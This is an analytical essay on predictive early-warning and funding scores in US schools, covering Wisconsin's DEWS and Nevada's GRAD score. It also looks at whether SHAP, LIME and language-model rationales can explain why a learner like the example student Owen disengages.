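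This argument assumes that support helps everyone by the same amount, which nobody has tested. If support instead helps one in ten of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate to do so, it produces 39 extra graduates per 1,000 in the first group and 32 in the second, so the individual scores are worth having. They also rank pupils better overall, with an AUC about 0.08 higher. The school-based approach also misses struggling pupils in successful schools, as the researchers acknowledge. About 10% of the pupils tested had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but weren't picked by the school-based model.

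Still, the result makes the individual flag much less valuable. The state was judging every child in four grades, using race and disciplinary record, for what may have been a small improvement over knowing which schools were struggling. Directing help to those schools is also close to what the department requested money for in 2011.

### What a correct ranking leaves out

Two ninth-graders might both have a score of 70 and have missed 22 days of school last year, one to look after a younger brother and the other to avoid bullies. DEWS may be right about the risk in both cases, but as with Owen's missing logins, the record doesn't show what help each student needs.

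Beside the overall colour, the dashboard rated each pupil separately on attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. Most of these ratings compared a count with a fixed limit. Missing more than 20 days gave a high-risk rating for attendance, for instance, and changing schools more than once gave one for mobility. Although the ratings look like reasons, they don't show how much attendance contributed to a pupil's score. That would take a feature attribution, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and even that wouldn't explain why the pupil missed school.

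A count of school moves doesn't show why a pupil moved, as Mia Townsend's account illustrates. She and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote about DEWS for The Markup after its investigation. Townsend had changed schools often. At 12 she began having panic attacks because of constant bullying, and her parents took her out of one school after visiting repeatedly and seeing no action. A record of that move would raise her mobility rating, but it wouldn't show that she left because the school had failed to act. A counsellor would have to ask her to find that out.

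Knowing the cause still doesn't show that help will work. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) notes that predicting a student's performance doesn't improve it unless someone acts, for example by providing tutoring or financial support. The pupils at highest risk may also not be the ones a school can help most. A pupil with a score of 30 might need housing, which a counsellor can't provide, while a pupil with a score of 80 might only need to retake one course. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the high-risk pupils their school-based model picked may have been closer to graduating and more responsive to support, because they had better attendance and test scores than the other high-risk group. To choose pupils by how much they would benefit, a school needs evidence about what happens to similar pupils with and without the help, and DEWS was never trained on that.

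### Was the flag at fault, or the support?

A defender of DEWS can argue that if schools had no money, time or guidance for helping the pupils it labelled red, a weak effect was to be expected and isn't the software's fault. Perdomo and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but they call it a conjecture that needs a closer study of how educators work.

The state had cut school funding just before DEWS arrived, and staff described being left to work things out for themselves. *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), co-written by the system's builder, Jared Knowles, looks at what districts and schools could do to make the predictions more useful. Earlier trials elsewhere had similar problems. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. About half of the schools were randomly assigned to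 adopt an early-warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades, and they had found the system hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

But schools did have some support, because the department offered on-site training and online guidance. The estimates in the table also cover only districts that opened the dashboard at least once a year, so schools ignoring the list can't fully explain them. And if, as the defence says, a flag works only where counsellors have time to act on it, most of the benefit may come from the counsellors. A fair test would give some schools the list alone, some extra counsellors alone, and some both. If the extra counsellors did just as well without the list, the state could keep them and stop producing the scores. Nobody ran that comparison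 in Wisconsin, so the evidence from there can't settle whether the scores are needed.

Any harm from the label matters more while its benefit is uncertain. Pupils told The Markup that "high risk" was stigmatising and discouraging. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate from Kenosha, said it made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Newton, who was working three jobs while taking college-level courses, pointed out that test scores and behaviour aren't always why people drop out. This handful of interviews shows that a label meant to bring help can feel like a judgement on the pupil who gets it, but not how many pupils the labels discouraged or whether teachers treated those marked red differently.

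The use of race in the scores also raises legal questions, which García Mathewson discussed with civil-rights lawyers in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. Under US law, a public body that treats people differently by race needs a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored way of pursuing it. Preventing dropout sounds like a compelling purpose, but that defence weakens if the state can't show that the system worked, or if data about whole schools would have been enough.

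### The state's answer

Townsend and Newton had never heard of DEWS until a reporter contacted them. Pupils can't question a score they don't know exists, so leaving the final decision with a counsellor did little to make anyone answerable to them. A department spokesperson declined to answer The Markup's questions and sent a short statement instead. She wrote that the data analysis wasn't racist: "It's math that reflects our systems." She said the education system itself was racist, which was why the department needed tools like DEWS. After seeing the findings, she added that The Markup had fundamentally misunderstood how the system worked, but didn't explain what it had got wrong.

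Her first point is partly right. If Black pupils graduate less often, an accurate model will give them lower scores on average, and hiding the difference wouldn't help them. But her point doesn't explain why equally at-risk pupils of different races got different scores, or why the guide for schools left race out.

On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores. In its letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff". The letter didn't mention accuracy, race or the effect on graduation. In August 2026 the department still stated on the dashboard page that the data was unavailable and that it was evaluating the system's future. It told schools to use their own local data in the meantime.

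Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of those pupils started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still look up their DEWS colours, so the record doesn't show that schools never needed DEWS.

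## Nevada: a score that decides which pupils count as at risk

Nevada uses a prediction similar to Wisconsin's to distribute school money. A counsellor in Wisconsin could ignore a red label, but in Nevada no teacher reviews the classification before the state distributes the money.

Nevada gives schools a base amount for every pupil and adds to it for certain groups, including pupils "at risk". The formula it adopted in 2019 counted every pupil eligible for free or cheaper school lunches as at risk. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*, a 2023 law changed the definition to the fifth of pupils "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate" and left the State Board of Education to decide how to measure that need.

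The measure is now the GRAD (Graduation Related Analytic Data) score, which predicts whether a pupil will graduate on time. The score comes from Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software every Nevada district uses for its records. Nevada was the first state to put a machine-learning score into its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation WestEd for the state's funding commission.

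### From a pupil's record to a school's budget

*A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) describes a model that draws on 150 million student-years of data and weighs 75 factors (WestEd says about 70). They include test scores, attendance, behaviour, household size, and how often pupils and parents log in to check grades. The model gives each pupil a score from 50 to 150, which can change daily. A lower score means a lower chance of graduating on time.

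Funding depends only on the score on or around 1 October. The education department finds the cutoff score for the lowest fifth of pupils statewide, which was 72 in the first year, and counts the pupils in each district at or below it. It leaves out English learners and pupils in special education because schools get other money for them. Each remaining pupil adds 35% of the base amount, which was $9,414 in the 2025 fiscal year, so a pupil just below the cutoff added $3,294 in funding and a pupil just above it added nothing.

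The state uses the previous year's count so that districts can set their budgets in advance. The October 2023 count relied on records from 2022–23 and determined funding for 2024–25, by which time a pupil may have left. One charter school leader told the commission that only three of his 800 pupils qualified, and that all three had already graduated.

### Fewer pupils, more money for each

Lieberman reports that 288,000 pupils qualified as at risk in 2022–23 and 63,000 a year later. The Nevada Independent puts the earlier figure at "more than 240,000", without tying it to one year. WestEd counts 63,047 pupils but dates them to 2022–23, probably because it uses the year the pupils were counted and Lieberman uses the funding year. Nevada has 485,000 pupils, so the lowest fifth would be about 97,000. Roughly a third of those 97,000 therefore brought in no at-risk funding, because they were English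 learners or in special education.

The extra funding rose from about $300 per pupil to $3,137. (Lieberman gives that year's base as $7,073, but $3,137 is 35% of nearly $9,000, so the two figures are inconsistent.) Officials credit targeting for the increase, but a larger budget also contributed. At $300 each, 288,000 pupils would have cost about $86 million, and the state spent $198.7 million under the new rule. Cutting the number of pupils multiplied the amount per pupil by about 4.6, and the larger budget multiplied it by a further 2.3.

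Some schools still lost heavily. At Mater Academy of Nevada, a group of three charter schools where nearly all pupils are poor, English learners or both, the number of funded pupils fell from about 1,700 to 45. Its head, Renee Fairless, was considering cuts to after-school tutoring.

The eligible group also changes a great deal from year to year. Tanner and colleagues compared the first two counts:

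| Reason | Pupils who left the group | Pupils who joined it |
|---|---|---|
| Their score crossed the line | 16,984 | 19,055 |
| They left or entered Nevada's public schools | 10,428 | 7,361 |
| They moved to or from English-learner or special-education funding | 1,996 | 738 |
| Total | 29,408 | 27,154 |

The number of pupils counted as at risk fell by under 4%, to 60,793, but 47% of the original group were no longer in it. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) summarizes these results and states that 43% of pupils who had not been at risk became so, which would be well over 100,000 children. But the 43% is the number of pupils new to the group divided by the size of the original group.

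The change was larger in some districts than in the state as a whole. Clark County, which has most of the funded pupils, lost only 49 of its 53,670. Washoe County lost 36% of its 5,057, and its at-risk funding fell from $15 million to $10 million, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*.

### Whom the score selects

Tanner and colleagues found that the score mostly identifies pupils whom older measures would also have identified. Of the pupils below the cutoff, 96% were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, and 74% were "directly certified" (they got free lunches automatically because their family received public assistance), compared with 42% of pupils statewide. The score also identified 54% of children in foster care. In maths, 70% of pupils below the cutoff scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 32% of other pupils.

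The model selected 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils and 9% of white pupils as at risk. Race and gender were among its inputs at the time. Great Basin Sun reports that the company has since removed them, so WestEd's figures describe an earlier version of the model. The funding commission was still discussing the use of gender in November 2025, which suggests that its members could see little of the model they were reviewing.

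The score's overlap with poverty and low marks is some evidence that it isn't selecting children at random, but doesn't show that it predicts graduation better than those simpler measures. WestEd calls the score more precise, but it assumed the algorithm was accurate and didn't test this. Infinite Campus claims about 95% accuracy, but roughly 81% of Nevada's pupils graduate on time, so predicting that everyone will do so would be about 81% accurate. A company executive also said that predictions are less reliable for a third-grader than for a ninth-grader who has been in the state since kindergarten, but at one charter school covering all grades, most of the at-risk money went to pupils in the elementary grades.

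WestEd studied schools with one star, the state's lowest rating. The rating triggers extra support, and 39% of at-risk pupils attend these schools. WestEd compared schools just below the one-star threshold with schools just above it, much as Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils in Wisconsin. In Clark County, the one-star rating raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all pupils and by 0.20 for at-risk pupils. In English the gains were 0.29 and 0.08, but the 0.08 gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are encouraging evidence for supporting whole schools, but WestEd didn't measure whether $3,000 attached to a pupil with a low GRAD score does any good either.

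### The case for targeting, and the complaints

The lunch measure no longer distinguished well between pupils. Federal rules let a school offer free meals to everyone once more than a quarter of its pupils qualify, and the state expected 380,000 pupils, or 78%, to count as eligible the following year. The Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) called the measure "overly broad". Spread over 380,000 pupils, the $198.7 million would be about $520 each. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the education department, argued that a school can't provide any service for $200 a pupil.

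Direct certification would be a middle course, and Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* argues for it. The advocacy group expects 90,000 to 100,000 pupils to qualify, while WestEd estimates nearly 150,000. At WestEd's estimate, the same money would come to about $1,300 per pupil. At least as many pupils would have left the at-risk group because their status changed as under the score, but the group would have been much larger. They would have made up 12% or 14% of it, depending on which of two conflicting figures in WestEd's report is right, compared with 27% under the score.

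Critics complain most about secrecy, because the list of factors is public but their weights are not. Selena Torres, a state legislator who also runs a charter school, said this made it hard for schools to know whom the state considers at risk, or to design support for them. She added that schools might not be entering some of the relevant information. Some principals interviewed by the Guinn Center, a Nevada research group, didn't know what the factors were and so may not have been recording them.

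Publishing the weights would let outsiders check how the model scores particular pupils. It would be less useful to a principal deciding what help to offer, because the score, like the labels in Wisconsin, doesn't show what a pupil needs. In Nevada, though, the school at least gets money to spend on help.

Educate Nevada Now also objects that schools lose money when they succeed. A pupil who improves with extra tutoring may rise above the line, and the school then loses the funding for that tutoring. The incentive is real, but the 16,984 pupils whose scores took them out of the group didn't necessarily improve. A pupil can cross the line without doing anything differently, because the line moves with everyone else's scores and the company retrains the model about once a year. A school can't easily tell whether a pupil improved or crossed the line for one of these other reasons.

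### What the model decided and what people decided

The model estimates one thing, a pupil's chance of graduating on time. Deciding who gets money took several other choices.

| Choice | Who made it | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "At risk" means at risk of not graduating | Legislature | Poverty, as in most other states |
| The lowest fifth qualifies | Legislature | Everyone below a fixed level of need |
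| The GRAD score is the measure | State Board of Education | Test results, or direct certification |
| How the factors combine into a score | Infinite Campus's model | A short index that anyone can calculate |
| Every funded pupil brings the same amount | Legislature | More money for lower scores |

Better data could improve the fourth choice, but the others depend on what Nevada thinks schools are for and how much it is willing to spend. Paul Johnson, the finance chief of a rural district, asked whether schools should guard only against the risk of not graduating or also against social, emotional and behavioural problems. That question can't be settled by a graduation model, however accurate. Educate Nevada Now describes a homeless pupil who didn't count as at risk and whose principal had worked hard to keep them on track. If the pupil really was likely to graduate, the model's prediction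 was correct, and the pupil was left out because of how the state had defined need.

Nevada's law fixed the share of pupils counted as at risk at a fifth before the model scored anyone for funding, so the resulting figure of 63,000 doesn't measure how many children are at risk. A fifth would still qualify if every pupil's chance of graduating rose by ten points, or fell. State officials said they were pleased that the number was now closer to the roughly 19% of pupils who don't graduate on time. It is close because they chose a fifth, and the pupils who qualify may not be the ones who don't graduate on time.

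Nevada's cutoff came from Infinite Campus's early-warning categories, which class pupils below the 5th percentile as high risk and those from the 5th to the 20th as medium risk. Charlie Kratsch, the company's founder, said it wasn't qualified to recommend where a state should cut off funding, but Nevada used its percentiles anyway. David Knight, who studies school finance at the University of Washington, said there was "zero research" on how much more it costs to educate a child with a score of 72 than a child with a different score. He would have preferred the money to taper off as scores rise. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) also favors this approach.

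The budget largely determined where the legislature drew the line in 2025. The Nevada State Board of Education's *“At-Risk” Subcommittee Meeting* (2025) records an account by Amanda Morgan of Educate Nevada Now, who helped draft that year's education bill. She said the drafters had removed the one-fifth limit but put it back because a spending bill had already fixed the amount per at-risk pupil, and adding pupils would have reduced that amount. She did not describe any dispute over how many children needed help.

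It isn't clear that having teachers review each classification would fix this. A school gains over $3,000 for each pupil it adds to the at-risk group, so its staff would have a strong reason to find more need. Because the group is fixed at a fifth of pupils, each pupil they added would displace one elsewhere. Teachers could still correct the records, for instance where nobody has entered a pupil's absences. But somebody has to defend the definition and the cut-off in public. At present, principals can't explain the score, the company disclaims responsibility for the cut-off, and officials can point to the score instead of defending their choices.

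### Where the decision stands

The state board's subcommittee spent much of 2025 looking for a replacement. In August it considered combinations of direct certification and low test results, and took no action. According to the Nevada State Board of Education minutes, members were still debating in October whether "quintile" meant a fifth of all pupils or the lowest fifth of test scores. The state's lawyer told them the law leaves the criteria to their discretion.

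The funding commission can recommend changes to the legislature. In November 2025, after hearing WestEd's results, it asked for several years of data, ways to smooth swings in funding, and work on a simpler index that approximates the GRAD score with fewer variables. It also agreed to revisit the fixed fifth. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Minutes Summary* (2026), from February, shows that the commission backed providing both types of funding for a pupil who is at risk and an English learner, provided the state finds more money. Doing this in full would cost about $200 million.

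The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote in April to count pupils on a single day in the current year, for both base and extra funding. That would remove the one-year delay, so schools would no longer get money for pupils who had already graduated. The group reviewing the at-risk definition made no recommendation because it was waiting for data, due in June or July, on what the money had achieved. The commission planned to discuss the score on 15 May. Its papers for 12 June include a draft bill request, but none has "at-risk" in its title. The board has to keep to a fifth unless the legislature, whose next regular session is in 2027, changes the law.

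## Explaining why a learner is disengaged

The scores in Wisconsin and Nevada could mark a pupil as at risk, but they couldn't show why. Owen's tutor has the same problem, because at least three causes fit his falling logins, missed quizzes and forum post ("I can't see the point of this") equally well.

The material may have become too hard for Owen. Perhaps he got lost in week five, avoids quizzes he expects to fail, and was writing about one line in a worked example. Or he may have started a job with evening shifts that leave him one free night a week for the course. Or he may be ill or in low mood, and so sees little point in most things.

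Each cause calls for different help. If the material is too hard, the student needs someone to go over week five with him. If he has a new job, he may only need later deadlines. If he is unwell, he needs someone to ask how he is and refer him to the right support. Extra exercises would help a student who finds the material hard, but could make things worse for one who is unwell. The causes can also overlap. For example, a student who works nights can fall behind and then find the material hard.

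### What a detector learns

Software detects disengagement by measuring a behaviour that can stand in for it. In *Brief but Impactful*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) counted how many steps 191 pupils at a US middle school completed per minute in MATHia, a program that splits maths problems into steps and gives hints. They chose steps over time spent because earlier research had found that completed steps predict learning better. But a pupil who completes nothing for five minutes may be stuck on a hard problem, chatting to a friend or upset. The researchers note that pupils who can solve a problem sometimes stop for motivational or emotional reasons.

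Other systems are designed to predict disengagement before it happens. *Detection of Disengagement from Voluntary Quizzes* (2025) describes a model built on four semesters of logs from 42 online courses at a distance-learning university. The model predicts which students will disengage from optional quizzes and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. Skipping an optional quiz is fairly weak evidence of a problem, because a student who already knows the material has little reason to take it.

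Even a model that predicts perfectly which students will leave might still give no information about why. Developers train these models on the records of earlier students, marking which ones later stopped and adjusting the model until the early traces predict that outcome. The training data doesn't include why those students left. If the model predicts that Owen will stop and he does, the prediction is correct whether he stopped because of a job or an illness.

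Unlike click data, a learner's writing can include the reason they are disengaged. In *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a course in which students communicate in writing with the AI agents that run it. They found strong links between dropping out and patterns in these exchanges, and predicted dropout with up to 95.4% accuracy. If Owen had typed that he was starting night shifts, a language model could report it. But a pattern such as shorter and shorter replies might predict dropout very well without explaining it.

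### What a Shapley value measures

Developers often try to get from a prediction to a reason by using feature attribution. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It is based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a prediction, an input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the inputs:

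Shapley value = average, over all orders, of (prediction with the input and those before it − prediction with only those before it)

Suppose a model predicts Owen's risk from two facts, his few logins and his missed quizzes. It predicts a risk of 0.2 with neither fact, 0.4 with the logins alone, 0.5 with the quizzes alone and 0.8 with both. The two facts can be added in either order.

| Order | Few logins add | Missed quizzes add |
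|---|---|---|
| Logins first, then quizzes | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Quizzes first, then logins | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two averages add up to 0.6, the full difference between 0.2 and 0.8. The order matters because the two facts raise the risk more together than separately. Separately they add 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.5 in all, and the Shapley value splits the remaining 0.1 equally between them.

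Real models have many more inputs. A ten-week course with 42 measures per week gives 420, and no computer could try every order, so SHAP software estimates the SHAP values from a sample of orders. A trained model also usually needs a value for every input, so the software "removes" an input by substituting values from other students. This can produce unlikely combinations, such as a student who hardly logs in but takes every quiz, and the model's predictions for such combinations may be unreliable.

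In the example, the missed quizzes moved the prediction more than the logins did. The SHAP values would be the same whether Owen was struggling, working nights or ill. They also don't show that his risk would fall by 0.35 if somebody persuaded him to take the quizzes, because missing them may be a symptom of another problem. *Detection of Disengagement from Voluntary Quizzes* uses SHAP to analyse "why certain students are at risk", but SHAP can only show why the model rated them as at risk.

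Feature attribution is still useful, mainly for finding mistakes. If Owen did take one of the quizzes and the platform lost the result, a tutor who sees that quizzes account for more than half of the increase in his risk knows to distrust the prediction. It can also reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a student's race. But it hardly helps with information that the records don't contain.

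### Five methods, different reasons

Attribution methods also disagree about which inputs most affected a model's predictions. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university. The courses covered signal processing (twice, with different students), geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as how regularly students worked and how much of each video they watched. They picked 100 students from each course, half of whom had passed, and applied five explanation methods to the same predictions.

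Two of the five explanation methods were versions of SHAP. A third, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a student's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The other two, CEM and DiCE, look for changes to the record that would or wouldn't alter the prediction.

The explanations grouped by method rather than by course, so the choice of method affected the list of important behaviours more than whether the students were learning signal processing or urban planning. The two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as they should, and DiCE was fairly close to them. LIME differed most from the others. In the first signal-processing course, it gave weight to only a few behaviours, all from the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first weeks. A tutor would ask what had changed recently after reading the LIME explanation, but might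 ask how the course had started after reading the one from CEM.

The methods measure different things, so this doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. A fact can contribute a lot on average without being part of the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. But a tutor who sees a chart headed "main reasons" won't know that another method would have produced a different one.

Swamy and colleagues also judged the methods against one course's own map of which weeks build on which. LIME, SHAP and CEM all partly detected that week five depends on week four. For week nine, which builds on weeks five and six, the results were much weaker and varied by method. The researchers acknowledge that the model might not use these dependencies. An explanation could therefore miss them and still describe the model correctly, or include them and match a teacher's expectations without describing the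 model correctly.

### Which explanation do educators trust?

If the methods disagree, an experienced teacher might be able to pick the best explanation. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Trusting the Explainers*, using nine EPFL courses, seven online and two "flipped" (students watched lectures before class). They interviewed 26 university educators in science and technology, five of them in a pilot. Each of the other 21 saw explanations for two courses from LIME, SHAP and an unnamed third method, which the researchers had deliberately altered by switching signs of passing into signs of failing.

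| Course | Trusted SHAP most | Trusted LIME most | Trusted the spoiled explanation most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped | 8 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 of 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 of 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 of 11 | 9 | 2 |

These numbers are calculated from the paper's percentages. The educators chose the spoiled explanation 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 expected from random picks. Only three of the 21 educators trusted the same method for both their courses.

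Swamy and colleagues' data gives only limited support to their suggestion that educators trusted whichever explanation matched what they already believed about students. Before seeing any explanations, the educators chose the behaviours they thought most important, and in only about a quarter of cases did these choices agree with the explanation they later trusted. The sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own networks. The explanations also described whole courses, and an educator might do better with an explanation of one student she knows.

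Eighteen of the 21 educators still suggested at least one way to improve a course, such as spreading out the quizzes or shortening the videos. These may well be good ideas, but the educators couldn't reliably spot a false explanation, so a teacher's ability to act on an explanation is poor evidence that it is correct.

### Turning the numbers into sentences

A bar chart of 42 behaviours is hard to read, so the same research group next used language models to put the results into words. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used the first five weeks of data from three online courses to predict which students would pass. They ran three explanation methods (LIME, CEM and a variant of LIME), gave the results to a language model with instructions for selecting causes, then had it write short advice to the student. With three language models and eight sets of instructions, they generated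 21,915 explanations for 315 students.

A prompt can settle an interpretive question before the model receives any student's data. One set of instructions tells the model to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control, which is sensible if the aim is to give advice. But Owen can't control an illness, and he has little control over a job he needs for the rent, so the model will pick something like irregular study habits instead. The general instructions also tell it to justify its conclusions only from the explanation method's results and the student's behaviour data. This prevents it from making up an illness, but it also means the text can only attribute his absence to his behaviour.

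The researchers checked whether the models had followed these instructions. Three experts marked 315 explanations, and GPT-4o, which had agreed with the experts on about 95% of answers in a test batch, marked the rest. For most sets of instructions, at least 92% of the explanations relied only on the explanation method's results. For one set, which asked the model to contrast what happened with what might have happened, only 45% to 65% did. Telling the model to rephrase the question before answering raised this to about 99%. So a small change in a prompt can determine whether a language model uses only the evidence it was given.

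The researchers then asked 114 university students, recruited online, to choose between explanations. They report that the students preferred the language-model versions 89.52% of the time. But each set contained three of these versions and only one conventional explanation, so choosing at random would have given 75% if the figure counts every choice of any of the three. The students also rated the language-model versions as more useful. One of these scored about 4.2 out of 5, against 3.6 for the conventional explanations.

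None of this tested whether the explanations were true. The researchers told participants that the explanations described their own performance, but they were based on other people's records. Participants could judge whether an explanation was clear and whether its advice seemed sensible, but they could not check it against their own lives.

*iLLuMinaTE* also reports that the predicted performance of simulated students improved by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. Participants chose an action for the following week, such as studying more regularly. The researchers then increased the matching behaviour in the data and used a model to predict the new results. The model had learned that people who study regularly tend to pass, which doesn't show that a student who is ill would pass if he logged in more regularly.

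### Plausible, faithful or true

An explanation of why a student disengaged can be good in three different ways. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, faithful if it accurately describes what produced the AI's output, and true of the student if he disengaged for the reason given.

An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. "Owen's risk is high mainly because he missed two quizzes" may describe the model faithfully, but it doesn't explain why he missed them. "Owen has started a night job" may be true, but it can't be a faithful account of a model that had no data on jobs. "Owen has lost sight of the course's relevance" is plausible, but could easily be neither faithful nor true. *From Prediction to Stewardship* cites research showing that natural-language explanations can be plausible and self-consistent without being faithful.

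Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to a model by deleting the inputs the explanation lists as important and running the model again. If the output barely changes, the explanation was wrong about the model. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applied this test to models that rate teaching quality, using about 6,000 segments of classroom transcripts. Deleting the sentences identified with SHAP typically shifted the rating further, and more consistently, than deleting those named in a language model's written rationale. The study covered teaching quality rather than disengagement, but its result is a reason to distrust fluent text as an account of how another model reached its score. A tutor would probably still find the written rationale easier to read.

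When a language model puts SHAP or LIME results into words, the explanation can go wrong in two ways. The text may not match the results, which the markers in *iLLuMinaTE* checked for. The results may also misdescribe the predictive model, in which case even an accurate summary of them is misleading. The disagreement between methods suggests that this is a real risk.

Newer systems also cite sources for their explanations. *Beyond classical and contemporary models* (2025), a preprint about predicting dropout among 4,423 distance learners, describes a system that writes a rationale for each student it flags, citing the institution's policies and records of past interventions. These sources can support claims about what the university usually does, but not about why a particular student stopped logging in. The main reported results, a gain of seven points on a standard accuracy measure and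 a 40% cut in the error of the system's predicted probabilities, evaluate its dropout predictions rather than its rationales.

*A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* is more careful about the student's own record. Each message to a programming student had to contain an observation, a next step and a way for the student to check the result, and software verified that any quoted code appeared in the student's work. After automatic repairs, 519 of 544 messages had all the required parts. This guards against invented evidence, a common failure of language models, but not against wrong conclusions from real evidence. The author therefore treats an unchanged resubmission as a fact about what the student did, and wants more evidence before drawing conclusions about how well the student manages their own learning.

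The easiest way to test an explanation of why a student disengaged is to ask the student. A student's return doesn't show that the explanation was right. Wang and colleagues built an agent that writes personalised emails to students who seem likely to drop out, and they report that it worked in a course system with over 3,000 students. If Owen came back after such an email, it might have described his problem correctly or just reminded him that the course existed.

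### Do teachers know better?

If software can't tell why Owen stopped, a teacher who knows him might be able to. Researchers have tested part of that idea by comparing teachers' ratings of their students with test results or with what the students say about themselves. They usually report a correlation, where 1 means the two measures line up perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Teachers judge achievement fairly well. Südkamp and colleagues' meta-analysis of 75 studies, summarised in *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students' Inclusion?*, found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' ratings and standardised test results. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* reports the same figure, but adds that the average is 0.53 when calculated another way and that results ranged from −0.03, which is no better than chance, to 0.84.

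Teachers judge abilities less accurately when they don't see them directly in schoolwork. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) combined 33 studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' judgments and students' measured abilities, with 0.50 for intelligence and 0.34 for creativity.

Agreement is even weaker for motivation. *Seeing eye to eye on student motivation* (2026) compared how 5,514 secondary students and their 212 teachers rated the students' motivation for school. The relationship between the two ratings was 0.26 on a standardised scale. Teachers tended to underestimate the motivation of boys and of students with a migration background. Teachers with a migration background seemed to judge somewhat better, but the study found no significant effect of teaching experience or of how well teachers knew their students. Research on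 pupils' anxiety and well-being also tends to find low to moderate agreement.

Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.26 may come from the measurement rather than the teachers. A test measured achievement independently, but students reported their own motivation, and their answers may be wrong or merely polite. Teachers and students also answered only one question each, which makes the measure noisy and lowers agreement. Still, the results don't support the idea that teachers can see how motivated students are just by being around them. Teachers have to infer motivation from behaviour, much as the software does, although they see more kinds of behaviour.

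More information doesn't always help, either. *How context influences the processing of relevant information and judgment accuracy* describes research in which teachers diagnosing a pupil's misconception picked out information that confirmed their first idea, including irrelevant information, and didn't look for evidence against it. A tutor who thinks Owen is lazy can find support for that in almost any log.

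These studies don't show that software is better, because they didn't compare teachers with a model on the same students' reasons for disengaging. *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, another meta-analysis, notes that statistical predictions tend to be more accurate than human judgment in many fields. That is a good argument for letting software estimate whether Owen will fail, because his final mark will show whether the estimate was right. The argument is much weaker for letting software explain why he stopped, because developers have no large collection of known reasons to train a model on.

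### Asking the student

A tutor's clearest advantage is that she can write to Owen and ask. The studies of teachers' accuracy hardly address this, since they measure what teachers believe rather than what they could find out. Collecting answers from students seems to help in the classroom. In a dissertation on teachers' judgments, Zhu found that teachers who used clickers, handheld devices on which pupils answer questions, judged their pupils by far the most accurately. But answering a question in class is much easier than telling a teacher about an illness.

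Contact with a person may also help when nobody knows the cause. In *Brief but Impactful*, tutors joined pupils by video call during their MATHia sessions. The pupils completed more steps during a visit and for some time afterwards, however long the visit lasted. The conversations followed by the biggest increases contained concrete, step-by-step help and clear organisation of the work. But tutors had instructions to visit pupils who were idle or making little progress, and some of those pupils might have started making more progress without a visit. Borchers and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the conversations because the pupil did nothing in the program within a minute, for example when a tutor only said hello or gave a brief explanation. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether asking a pupil how things are going helps.

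Software can also ask the student. After Owen's second missed quiz, the platform could send him a message: "We've noticed you haven't been around much. Is the material too hard, are you short of time, are you unwell, or is it something else?" Such a message costs almost nothing to send, reaches every student, and doesn't require a tutor's time. The platform also doesn't have to infer his mood from his face or voice. If he answers that he has started a night job, the platform has the information that was missing from the log.

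This weakens the objection considerably, because software could now find out about the job too. If an institution leaves the question to overworked tutors, they may never ask it. A student who would rather not admit to a lecturer that he is lost may even find software easier to talk to.

But the students who have stopped logging in are the least likely to see the message or reply to it, so most answers will come from those who are still partly engaged. A list of options can also steer the reply. Owen may click "short of time" because it is the least embarrassing option, while a tutor who knows him might notice that he sounds worse than that. He might hide the same thing from the tutor, though, so the difference is one of degree, and measuring it would require asking students both by message and through a tutor.

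Students may also not know why they have lost interest. A student who has been in a low mood for weeks may sincerely say that the course is boring. An answer from Owen is much better evidence than his clicks, but someone still has to interpret it.

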